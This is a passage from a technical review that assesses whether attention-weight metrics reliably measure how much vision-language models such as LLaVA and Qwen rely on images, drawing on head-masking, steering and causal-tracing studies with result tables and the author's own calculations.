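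They also recommend using the plots to identify characteristics specific to a dataset. That use is reasonable, but if researchers take similar plots as evidence that the metric is reliable and different plots as evidence that the datasets differ, no result would count against its reliability. To avoid this, they would have to state in advance which datasets should produce similar plots.

### What the comparisons can detect

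Bi and colleagues report no reliability coefficient (a number for how closely repeated measurements agree), so their claim of consistency depends largely on how the plots look. A scatter plot of a thousand unlabelled points can look the same on two datasets even if individual heads have swapped positions. Suppose head A has an image share of 0.8 and a concentration of 0.3 on one dataset, while head B has 0.2 and 0.9. If the two swap values on the next dataset, the plot doesn't change, but a researcher who picked head A as the visual head would now have the wrong one.

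A correlation between each head's values on the two datasets would reveal the swap. Researchers could compare it with the correlation between two random halves of one dataset, which shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. Bi and colleagues report correlations between different models on the same PointQA questions, not between datasets. These are above 0.8 for models from the same family and below 0.1 for models from different families.

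The figure is high because LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and ViP-LLaVA-7B all started from the same language model, Vicuna, and inherited its attention heads. Training on images evidently did not change these heads much, so part of the attention pattern may come from a model that had never processed an image.

The low figure is hard to interpret because heads within a layer have no natural order. Swapping heads 5 and 12 along with their weights would not change the model's output. There is therefore no reason to expect head 12 in a Mistral model to correspond to head 12 in a Vicuna model, and two separately trained models could have identical kinds of heads and still show almost no correlation. Bi and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, but a fair comparison between families would first have to match heads that do similar things.

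Comparisons by size have a related problem. Bi and colleagues found that the most active heads were in the middle layers of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models but in later layers of the 3.8-billion-parameter one. They suspect the smaller model's limited capacity explains the difference. However, that model is the only one built on Phi-3, so the effects of size and model family can't be separated.

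Bi and colleagues compared datasets using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. If they computed it between the clouds of points, it would be zero in the swapped-heads example, because it matches points regardless of which head they belong to. They single out the result that POPE was distinct from the other benchmarks for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

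POPE's yes-or-no questions differ from the rest, so a difference in attention could be real. But all nine models answered the same questions, so a difference caused by the questions should appear in most of them. If it appears mainly in one, the cause is more likely something specific to that model. Bi and colleagues conclude that attention patterns could help predict performance on related benchmarks. To test this, they would need to check whether datasets with similar attention patterns also have similar accuracy.

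### Masking the selected heads

The study's strongest link to behaviour comes from an experiment in which Bi and colleagues removed heads and measured the loss of accuracy. They divided each model's layers into an early, a middle and a late third. In each third, they masked either the 20 heads with the highest scores or 20 random heads. For the model labelled LLaVA-1.5-7B, the losses in percentage points were:

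| Heads masked | MMBench | POPE | QBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| early, top 20 | 24.43 | 28.21 | 20.86 |
| early, random 20 | 3.30 | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| middle, top 20 | 11.86 | 15.34 | 10.39 |
| middle, random 20 | 1.98 | 2.91 | 2.15 |
| late, top 20 | 6.56 | 7.21 | 5.14 |
| late, random 20 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.50 |

The selected heads mattered more than the random ones on all three datasets, and in the early third the loss was more than six times as large. This is better evidence than similar-looking plots because it relates the head scores to an outcome, and the relation holds on every dataset. It supports the ranking of heads, but not the claim that a higher image share means more reliance on the image.

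Masking the top 50 early heads lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE by 69.91 points, to about 16%. A model that could not use the image and always answered "yes" would score about 50%, because "yes" is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions. The masked model scored far below that, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers, which suggests that the heads also did work unrelated to the image. Accuracy was even lower, about 11%, with 100 of the other early heads masked.

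The random heads are also an imperfect control. Bi and colleagues drew them from the same third of the network, but not necessarily from the same layers. Their ranking formula favours the very first layers, so the top 20 heads may cluster there while the random 20 spread over about ten layers. If the first layers are more fragile, an effect of depth would be wrongly attributed to the ranking. Drawing as many random heads from each layer as there are top-20 heads in that layer would rule this out.

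There are also errors in the numbers. Bi and colleagues print the results in two tables, which give different accuracies for the same unmasked models:

| Model, as labelled | Table | MMBench | POPE | QBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | early layers only | 75.44 | 85.27 | 63.73 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | all layers | 73.61 | 79.67 | 59.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | early layers only | 77.64 | 85.54 | 66.64 |
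| LLaVA-1.5-7B | all layers | 75.44 | 85.27 | 63.37 |

The first and last rows belong to different models but are identical except for two transposed digits. One table may have its column labels swapped, but switching them does not reconcile the other two rows.

Some of the losses for LLaVA-1.6-7B are suspicious too. Masking the top 20 early heads and masking 80 other early heads both lower the score by exactly 41.47 points on POPE and 21.22 on QBench. Three more values repeat to two decimals in the same way, which looks like a copying error. The gap between selected and random heads is probably too large to come from such errors alone, but the exact sizes are unreliable until someone repeats the experiment.

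### Whether attention settles on the right image

A metric can also be more specific than the total attention on an image. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 2 to 20 images and a question that can be answered from only one of the images. Its metric, attention accuracy, is the percentage of questions for which the model's attention focuses on that image.

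They read attention from the words of the question and of the model's own output, which includes written reasoning. For each image *i* in a layer, they compute the average weight

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\frac{1}{m\,n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} a^{h}_{jk}$$

where *H* is the set of heads, *m* is the number of text tokens, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens in the image, and *a* is the weight from text token *j* to image token *k* in head *h*. The image with the highest σ counts as the one the layer focuses on. They then combine the last few layers in one of several ways, for example by averaging σ or by counting how many layers focus on each image.

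Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted the tasks into an easy group of 537 questions, such as matching a caption to an image, and a hard group of 528, such as answering questions about documents. They report:

| Model | Attention accuracy, easy | Attention accuracy, hard | Answer accuracy, easy | Answer accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 86.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99.6 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 78.2 |
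| InternVL2-8B | 96.0 | 72.8 | 87.9 | 74.6 |

The values are lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, but the models' ranking stays the same. A metric that responds to difficulty and ranks models reliably should produce this pattern, although three models would also rank in the same order twice by chance one time in six.

A larger comparison in the same study is less favourable, because the order of the models depends considerably on the task. Across six models, including a smaller version of each of the three, the rank correlation between easy and hard tasks is only 0.66 (own calculation). The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL comes last on the easy tasks and third on the hard ones. On a further task, finding the picture most similar to a given one, it comes second, ahead of the much larger LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

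The metric was more stable within a single task when the researchers changed the attention source. On the similarity task, they measured attention from either the text or the given picture. The values differed by at most 3.2 points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same. This is a meaningful test of reliability because the choice of source can greatly change which heads seem important.

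Wang, Xu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the images five times. Attention accuracy varied by less than one point on average, while answer accuracy varied by four to five points. They conclude that attention accuracy is the more robust measure. Stability is desirable because the order of the images shouldn't affect which one holds the answer. But the order did affect the models' answers, and attention accuracy barely changed, so it doesn't capture this part of the models' behaviour.

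Some of this stability comes from calculating attention accuracy only for correctly answered questions. If shuffling turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the calculation excludes that question, even though the model's behaviour changed. The metric also covers different questions for different models. On the hard tasks, it covers about 458 questions for Qwen2-VL-7B and 394 for InternVL2-8B (own calculation).

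The final value is also the best result over three ways of combining layers and over different numbers of layers. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound and report that the choice among the three ways makes only a marginal difference. However, the values generally rise and then fall as more layers are included, and smaller models peak sooner. Picking the best setting after seeing the results raises every score and can raise some more than others. Choosing the setting on half of the questions and reporting the result on the other half would avoid this.

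Dividing by the number of image tokens may matter here as it does for the MDI, since an image with more tokens can receive more total attention and still have a lower σ. LLaVA-OneVision gives every image the same number of tokens, and the researchers' limits for Qwen2-VL allow only about 256 to 426 per image. InternVL2 cuts images into a variable number of tiles, so its token counts can differ more. This variation may contribute to InternVL2's low score on the hard tasks, although nobody has tested whether it does.

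The researchers tried to validate the metric by having GPT-4o check the reasoning behind Qwen2-VL-7B's correct answers on the easy tasks. GPT-4o found no errors, which agrees with an attention accuracy of 100%. But even a metric that always returned "focused on the right image" would agree just as well. The check would be more informative on the hard tasks, where attention is sometimes misplaced.

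Attention accuracy was also computed for wrong answers on four of the six hard tasks. InternVL2-8B focused on the right image in 81.8% of these cases, compared with 72.8% for correct answers across all six tasks. A model can therefore often attend to the right image and still fail. Because the two figures cover different sets of tasks, they don't show that attention is better when the model is wrong.

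### Stable contributions from heads

Properties of heads other than attention weights can also repeat. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, measured how much each head contributes to the answer when a model is asked to name the main object in a picture. They used 200 pictures whose main object each model named correctly.

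For every picture, they disabled a random 75% of the heads, recorded the score of the correct word, and repeated this 10,000 times. To disable a head, they replaced the image's key and value vectors in that head with averages from 100 other pictures, so the head could still process the text but received no information about the particular picture. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the score from which heads were intact, and took each head's coefficient as its contribution.

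In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these contributions barely depended on the question's wording. Across nine alternative prompts, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.91, where 1 means the same pattern of contributions. Kim and colleagues report similarly consistent patterns for photographs, sketches and clip art. Contributions varied more with the object shown. The model used similar heads for pictures of the same object, and related objects tended to group together.

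The contributions stay similar when the wording or drawing style changes, which shouldn't matter much for naming an object, and they differ when the object changes. This combination is more convincing than stability alone. One weakness is that a few heads contribute to almost every picture, which raises all the similarities. The similarity of 0.91 would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity for pictures of different objects.

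Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its image attention weight. In the LLaVA models, early heads had high image attention but contributed little. The stability of heads' contributions is therefore not evidence that attention weights are valid measures.

This seems to conflict with the masking experiment, where removing early heads ruined the model's performance. The results probably differ because Bi and colleagues removed entire heads, while Kim and colleagues removed only the information specific to the picture. Both results make sense if the early heads do something essential that has little to do with what the picture shows.

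### Other reasons for a metric to stay the same

A head's attention can depend on position instead of content. For example, some heads in language models mostly attend to the previous token. LLaVA-1.5 always places 576 image tokens in a similar prompt, so a head whose attention depends on position will give image tokens a similar share of its attention on every dataset, whatever the pictures show.

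An extreme case is a head that gives every token the same weight. If 576 of an input's 650 tokens are image tokens, the head's image share is 0.89 (own calculation), and it will stay near 0.89 on any dataset with questions of similar length. In LLaVA-1.6, with about 1,500 image tokens and 70 text tokens, the share rises to 0.96. Bi and colleagues found that nearly all heads in LLaVA-1.6-7B attend more to the image than those in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they attribute this partly to the larger number of image tokens. Attention sinks can also stabilise the share. If a start marker takes half of a head's attention in every prompt, only the other half can vary.

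The datasets may also be less diverse than one would expect from their number. Bi and colleagues' own analysis indicates that the answer settles early on four of the five, all but PointQA. The models therefore seem to work in much the same way on both datasets in six of the ten possible pairs. It is unsurprising for a metric to be stable across those six, and the four pairs that include PointQA are a harder test.

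Averaging over thousands of questions can also make a metric look stable. If a head's image share has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, its mean over 5,700 questions has a standard error of 0.0013 (own calculation). The mean will be almost the same in another sample of that size from the same dataset, even though the image share varies from question to question.

One way to test these explanations is to remove the part of attention that depends on the input. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid and colleagues (2022) did this with text-only models by replacing the attention weights with constants averaged over many inputs. Performance on six tasks fell by only 8% on average relative to their baseline, and replacing half of the weights made little or no difference. A fixed attention pattern can be useful to a model, but because it is the same for every input, it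 cannot show how the model processed a particular input.

Their result may not carry over to current multimodal models. The models they tested were older and smaller and processed no images, and the better ones lost more from the change. Kim and colleagues' method of disabling heads is close to a visual version of this experiment. If every head receives the same average keys and values, the answer cannot depend on the picture, so image reliance is zero. To the extent that this replacement preserves the model's natural attention distribution, as Kim and colleagues say it does, the image attention share can look normal even though the model has no access to the picture. They do not report how closely the shares match, and averaging the keys probably smooths out some peaks.

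A simpler test would be to run the metric on blank images and random noise of the same size as the originals. If the resulting plots look like those for real photographs, the consistency across datasets comes mostly from the model and the layout of its prompt. If they differ clearly, the metric responds to image content, although that response could be unrelated to the model's answers.

### When a valid metric should change

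A metric of image reliance should give different values for some datasets, like the questions about bananas and crowds in the first section. Suppose that removing the images lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to 50% on one dataset and from 70% to 65% on another. The model relies on the images far more on the first dataset, so a metric that gives both datasets the same value fails to measure this difference.

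Bi and colleagues' first result, that raw attention weights differed between PointQA and the simpler benchmarks, may have been the more informative one. They attribute the difference to PointQA requiring the model to "look twice", first to identify the object and then to count all the others like it. If that is right, the weights changed because the models' behaviour changed, and replacing them with a metric that looks more consistent would discard a real signal.

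The same argument applies to the 13-billion-parameter models. Their plots vary least across datasets, which could mean that the metric is most reliable for them or that it is least sensitive. Insensitivity would be a serious problem because the metric is proposed as a substitute for benchmark testing. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores about 85% on POPE and about 65% on QBench, and a metric with the same value on both could not predict the gap. Part of the gap exists because guessing is easier with two options than with four, but a substitute for benchmarks would have to account for that too.

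Variation across datasets doesn't prove that a metric is valid either. Multiple-choice questions such as MMBench's list their options in the prompt, and 100 extra text tokens would lower the image share of the perfectly even head from 0.89 to 0.77 (own calculation). Its image share would therefore differ between datasets, and might by chance differ in the expected direction, even though that head's attention doesn't depend on the content of the picture or the question.

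A change in the metric is useful, rather than accidental, if it follows an independent measure. For each model, researchers could first rank the five datasets by how much accuracy the model loses without the images, then check whether the metric gives the same order at equal prompt lengths. Five datasets can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely to arise by chance, and each further model would add another test.

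## Interventions on attention heads and pathways

Repeated measurements show where a model attends, but not whether its answer depends on the information there. To test that, researchers change the attention and check whether the answer changes. They can mask selected heads by blocking their connections to the image, or steer them by forcing them to attend to a chosen region.

### What masking and steering do

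Both methods change a head's scores before the softmax turns them into attention weights. To mask a head, the researcher subtracts a very large number from the score of every image token. These tokens then get practically no weight, and the remaining tokens divide the attention among themselves. To steer a head, the researcher adds a number *β* to the scores in the target region, subtracts *β* from the scores in the rest of the image and leaves the text alone. For the head in the kite example from the first section, the weights would be (own calculation):

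| Token | No intervention | Masking | Steering to the kite, *β* = 3 | Steering to the kite, *β* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| image: sky | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| image: kite | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| "kite" | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| "colour" | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The image tokens stay intact, and all other heads can still attend to them. This masking is narrower than removing whole heads, as Bi and colleagues did, because a masked head still processes text. Strong steering, at *β* = 10,000, stops the head from attending to the text, even though the aim was only to redirect its attention within the image.

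Masking tests whether the model depends on the heads (necessity), and steering tests whether the heads can change the answer (steerability). A head can have one property without the other. A head that the model doesn't normally use might still change the answer when a researcher forces it to copy only one region. Conversely, a model may depend on a head that can't change the answer by itself, because the other heads continue to supply information from the original region.

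### Twelve ways to select visual heads

Earlier studies had each used only one of the two tests, steering or masking. According to Kadir and Sonntag, Gandikota and Bau validated their "gaze heads" by steering, and the model's answers followed the comic panel it was steered toward 83.1% of the time. Park and colleagues validated their "visual retrieval heads" by masking. Each team compared its heads with a single random set. The teams also selected their heads differently, so it was unclear whether they had found the same mechanism.

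Kadir and Sonntag combined the choices behind both methods and applied both tests to each resulting selection of heads. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures, either comic panels or photographs, and ranked its heads by their attention to one target picture. The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the answer. For each of the 12 combinations of question type, attention source and image collection, they selected 100 heads, about 9% of the heads in the model.

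The first section gave the median overlaps between these selections. The ranges around the medians are wide:

| What changes | Pairs compared | Shared heads out of 100, median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 10 | – | 96–99 |
| image collection | 5 | 84 | 78–91 |
| question type | 4 | 55 | 35–79 |
| attention source | 8 | 49 | 36–79 |

Two unrelated sets of 100 heads would share about nine (own calculation), so even the lowest overlaps are well above chance. Which heads are selected depends less on the dataset than on the researcher's other choices. However, the new pictures are a fairly mild test, because both collections use the same layout of six panels in a row.

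Much of the disagreement comes from reading attention from the last token, a common choice because the model predicts its answer from there. Selections for the two question types shared only 35 to 37 heads when the researchers used the last token, but 73 to 79 when they used the question's words. For questions that name an object, selections based on the question's words and the answer's words shared 70 to 79 heads, while those based on the last token shared only 46 to 51 with either.

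Small selections of heads are less stable. When heads were ranked by attention from the question's words on object questions, comics and photographs gave the same top head, but only about a third of the top three to eight heads matched. The overlap levelled off at 80% to 85% from about 40 heads upwards. A claim about a handful of visual heads needs its own reliability check, because the figure for the top 100 doesn't apply to smaller sets.

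### Scoring necessity and steering

For necessity, Kadir and Sonntag asked multiple-choice questions about single photographs ("Which of the following is shown in this image?"). They took the probabilities of the four answer letters, scaled to add up to 1, so they needed no judge to interpret free text. They masked a set of heads *S* twice, once with a photograph that shows the correct answer *c* (matched) and once with a photograph of something not among the options (mismatched). The Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) is the difference between the two drops in probability:

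$$\text{NCS} = \big[P(c) - P(c \mid \text{mask } S)\big]_{\text{matched}} - \big[P(c) - P(c \mid \text{mask } S)\big]_{\text{mismatched}}$$

For the heads selected with photographs, object questions and attention from the question's words, masking lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.883 on matched images and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on mismatched images. The score is the drop on matched images minus the drop on mismatched images, or 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

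The steering score, called CERS, uses a grid of four photographs. The researchers steer the same heads once towards the photograph that matches the correct letter *c* and once towards the photograph for a wrong letter *d*:

$$\text{CERS} = P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)$$

Suppose a grid shows a violin, a goldfish, a teapot and a tent, and the letter for the violin counts as correct. If that letter gets a probability of 0.70 when the heads are steered towards the violin and 0.45 when they are steered towards the goldfish, the item scores the difference, 0.25 (invented figures). A general bias towards the violin would raise both probabilities, so subtracting one from the other largely removes it. The published score is the mean over all items. It is 0 if the direction of steering makes no difference, and negative if steering towards a photograph makes the model less likely to choose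 it.

The scores of the 12 selections were:

| Question gives | Attention read from | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photographs | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a position | last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.159 |
| a position | answer | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.073 |
| a position | question | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| an object | last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 | −0.132 |
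| an object | answer | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.102 |
| an object | question | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.148 |

### Which heads the model needs

None of the four selections based on the last token had a clear effect in the necessity test, which masks the selected heads. For position questions, the last-token selections from comics and photographs share 81 of their 100 heads, so the ranking is fairly reliable across these datasets. Yet masking either set left the answers practically unchanged, so the ranking consistently selects heads that the model doesn't need for this task.

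Ranking heads by image attention alone did no better. The 100 heads with the most attention on image tokens had a necessity score of −0.002. This is direct evidence against treating a high image attention share as a sign that the model relies on a head. But Kadir and Sonntag measured this attention at the last prompt token too, so ranking heads by total attention from the question's words to the image could give a different result.

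They compared each selection with 20 matched random sets, which had the same number of heads in every layer and excluded the selected heads. All four selections based on the question's words beat all 20 sets, as did three of the four based on the answer's words. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to remain significant after correction for testing 12 selections. They therefore drew 250 random sets for the two highest-scoring selections. Both beat all 250, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations, and remained significant after correction. The other ten could not have reached significance with only 20 random sets, so their failure to do so is little evidence against them.

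The mismatched photographs were meant to cancel out general damage from masking, but they do this poorly because the model is already close to guessing on them and has little accuracy to lose. As a further check, the researchers masked image attention in sets chosen to cause general damage, including attention sinks, three whole layers, and 200 or 400 random heads. These sets scored at most 0.025, so the effect of 0.125 is unlikely to come merely from disturbing many heads.

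A stricter version hides one photograph in a four-photograph grid from the selected heads and compares the effect of hiding the right photograph with the effect of hiding another. Greying out the photograph completely gives a maximum score of 0.716. The eight selections based on question or answer words scored between 0.18 and 0.38, and the four based on the last token scored at most 0.007. Two of those four, with scores of 0.004 and 0.001, still scored higher than all 100 random sets because the random sets hardly varied. A selection can therefore differ statistically from random heads and have almost no effect.

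The effect was smaller in other Qwen models. The best kind of selection, which used object questions and attention from the question's words, scored 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a selection based on the last token scored nearly as high, at 0.024, so last-token selections aren't weak in every model.

Qwen3.5-9B is another exception. On a wider set of benchmarks, its last-token selection scored 0.223, about the same as the other selections. This may be because there were few heads to choose from. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 128 heads with attention weights, and if the larger model has the same number, any two selections of 100 must share at least 72 (own calculation). A random control that excludes the selected heads would have only 28 to draw from.

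### How much random heads vary

In the steering test, no selection clearly outperformed its matched random sets. The photograph selection based on object questions and the question's words had the highest necessity score, but its steering score was 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random sets.

A single random set of heads is a poor control for steering at this strength, because scores for individual sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. A selection that scores 0.148 would look highly specific compared with the lowest-scoring set and useless compared with the highest. Even the 20 random sets for one selection, all with the same number of heads per layer, differed by up to 1.1. Using a single set would be much less of a problem when testing necessity, where the 250 random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007.

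Some of Kadir and Sonntag's own comparisons have this weakness. On eight other benchmarks, four selections based on the question's words scored 0.09 to 0.29 on steering, while their random sets scored between −0.14 and 0.01. Each selection had only one random set, which weakens this apparent success. On 11 tasks that require the model to pick out one of four pictures, random heads reached 73% of the score of a last-token selection (0.102 compared with 0.139), but this result also came from a single random draw. The researchers list the single draws among their limitations.

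A head also can't steer an answer that doesn't depend on the picture. On one set of maths questions, the model scored 0.850 with a blank grey image and 0.825 with the real one, and selected and random heads both had a steering score of 0.069.

The failure to beat random heads may depend on steering strength. All of these scores use *β* = 10,000, the default in the published code for gaze heads. At that strength, a steered head that can attend to the region attends to nothing else, so steering any set of 100 heads removes whatever they contributed from the text. In a pilot with *β* = 3, the two selections with the highest necessity scores had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Five random sets per selection are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is large enough that the main result should be read as a finding about very strong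 steering. Repeating the test at *β* = 3 with a few hundred random sets would be more useful than running another benchmark.

### From the image to the question to the answer

When Kadir and Sonntag masked their most necessary heads only while the model processed the words of the question and the answer options, the score was 0.140, about the same as when they masked them everywhere. Masking the same heads only at the last token, from which the model predicts the answer, gave a score of 0.000. These heads evidently affect the answer before the model reaches that token.

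The question's tokens come after the image in the prompt, and by the late layers they contain information from it. The last token can then get that information from the question's tokens, so its direct attention to the image may be close to zero even if the answer depends entirely on the image. A metric based on the last token's direct attention to the image would miss that dependence.

Several 2026 studies tested this route by cutting its parts separately. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B an image and a text that support different answers, and an instruction about which to follow. The study blocked connections in three layers at a time. Cutting the path from the image to the instruction shifted the model towards the wrong answer when it was supposed to follow the image, while cutting the path from the image to the generated answer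 made little difference. Cutting the path from the instruction to the answer in the deeper layers sharply reduced how often the model followed the instruction.

The instruction does not seem to matter only because it is close to the answer. The researchers compared blocking the words that say which source to use with blocking words about the format, such as a request to answer with a single word. Both stand near the end of the prompt, but only blocking the words about the source had much effect. The researchers also applied the logit lens to the instruction tokens. In the early layers, the predictions favoured the eventual answer about half the time, as expected by chance. In deeper layers, they did so in more than 95% of cases.

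Zhang, Xu and colleagues then selected heads by how far each one moved these predictions towards the source named in the instruction, rather than by attention weights. When they blocked the output of 40 such heads, about 5% of the total, the model failed in roughly 60% of the cases where it had previously followed an instruction to use the text. Blocking 40 random heads had little effect. With 30 of the selected heads blocked, the model's accuracy at reading text in images was 63.3%, compared with 63.1% before. So these heads matter for choosing between conflicting sources, but apparently not for using images in general.

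The route doesn't always run through the instruction. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave two 7-billion-parameter models videos with two nearly identical descriptions in Italian, one correct and one wrong. They stopped different parts of the text from attending to the video in all layers. The accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Text cut off from the video | Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
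|---|---|---|---|---|
| instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| description A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| description B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| the entire prompt | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

Without the video, the models scored 13 to 19 points lower. Cutting off the prompt text therefore removed more than 80% of the video's benefit in all four cases (own calculation), even though the response could still attend to the video directly. The instruction in this study was "Choose the correct description", which doesn't describe the scene. In *Instruction Anchor*, the crucial words were those that named the source. In both studies, information seems to gather at the words that matter for the choice, so a metric that measures attention from "the question" may need to include the answer options.

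The pattern was less clear for questions about the order of events. When the researchers scored the full descriptions, both models did worse than chance on these questions even with the video, at 43% and 44%. On descriptions with the word "while", accuracy was 13% and 17%. The models seem to prefer certain wordings regardless of the video, which makes the effect of blocking hard to interpret.

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) estimated how much information about the answer is found only in the image tokens, only in the question tokens, in both, or only in their combination, for every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, the question tokens alone accounted for about 82% of this information. They conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its representation of the question early on, so a small effect from blocking image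 attention in late layers doesn't prove that the image is irrelevant.

The indirect route fits the other studies, but the estimates are shaky. Information about an answer can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify it. On one task, the four parts add up to 25.6 bits, which would require about 50 million equally likely answers (own calculation). When Wu, Zhang and Zhou cut all connections from the image to the question in LLaVA-1.6 on another task, the information found only in the question tokens rose by 9.5%. They interpret this as compensation, but question tokens that can't attend to the image have no visual evidence to compensate with, so the estimate must partly reflect something else. The blocking studies that measured changes in the models' answers are better evidence for the indirect route.

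### Attention at the word that needs the image

The answer's direct attention to the image can also matter. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave four models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle in a fixed format ("The fruit in the image is ... The answer to the math puzzle is ..."). For each generated token, the researchers averaged the attention on the image over all layers and heads, then subtracted the average over all steps and samples.

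Attention to the image peaked when the models produced the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when they produced the number. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too. To test whether the peak matters, they blocked attention to the image at different moments. They either blocked only the token that the model was working on or also blocked every earlier token that comes after the image, which closes the indirect route as well. The share of correctly named fruits was:

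| Blocked tokens and moment | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| current token, at the fruit's name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| all tokens after the image, at the fruit's name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| all tokens after the image, at "The fruit in the image is" | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

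This is the strongest evidence for an attention metric among these studies. The attention rises at a predictable moment, and blocking it then lowers accuracy by 19 to 59 points, while blocking it a few words earlier does not lower it. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, also blocking the indirect route lowers accuracy by another 18 points, so both routes carry information in these models.

It is less clear why direct attention matters so much more here than in the experiments with conflicting sources or videos. One plausible reason is that the fruit task doesn't name any candidates, so the model has to produce a word that appears nowhere in the text. In the video task, each description mentions objects and events that the model can compare with the scene while it reads the prompt. If this explanation is right, the best attention source depends on the task, and a metric that always uses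 the same source will work better on some datasets than on others.

Results from the smallest model suggest that accuracy after blocking does not simply measure the visual information that is left. The model was more accurate when the researchers blocked more connections (31.1%) than when they blocked only the current token (6.4%). Gupta and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the model failed. With only the current token blocked, it more often denied that there was a fruit or named a noun from the puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money". Such answers are always wrong, whereas a guess of "apple" is sometimes right. Accuracy after blocking therefore partly measures how well a model guesses.

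Some peaks also don't indicate a need for the image. Attention to the image stayed high for one more step after the fruit's name, because the name itself had become the latest input. Attention to the puzzle peaked at the right moment, but the two models with reported maths results solved only about 4% of the puzzles. The start marker received about 0.3 of the attention in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but blocking it throughout raised fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1%. Subtracting the average removes a constant like this from the metric, leaving the change from word to word.

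Increasing attention can also help if it is done at the right word. In another task, the models had to state how two objects are arranged in an image and how a conflicting caption describes them. Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention on the image at the first word describing the image's arrangement, and the attention on the caption at the first word describing the caption's arrangement. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's rate of getting both parts right rose from 21.3% to 49.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose attention already peaked in the right places, improved only from 50.7% to 53.4%. When they increased attention to the image throughout the response, the scores fell to 8.6% and 16.1%. A higher share of attention on the image is evidently not better in general, and an average over the whole response would hide the difference between the helpful and the harmful increase.

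### Influential image tokens away from the object

Many attention metrics count attention on the queried object as correct and attention elsewhere as misplaced. This assumes that the tokens at the object's position are the ones that matter. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested the assumption with causal tracing, starting with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. They ran it on a clean image and on a noisy version. Then they ran the noisy version again, but replaced one token's vector in one layer with the vector from the clean run. The token's causal effect is the fraction of the lost score that this restores:

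$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

For example, with invented scores of 0.30 for the clean image, 0.10 for the noisy one and 0.20 after the replacement, the effect is 0.5. The researchers compared each token's effect with the overlap between its patch and a box around the queried object. Across 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062. In six larger models, it was between −0.02 and 0.09, depending on the model and the kind of corruption, but the researchers describe these larger-model results as preliminary.

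The finding is plausible because a vision encoder mixes information between patches. A token at the edge of the picture can carry information about an object in the middle, so attention to that token would look misplaced when it isn't. A metric that counts only attention inside the object's bounding box would underestimate how much the model uses the object.

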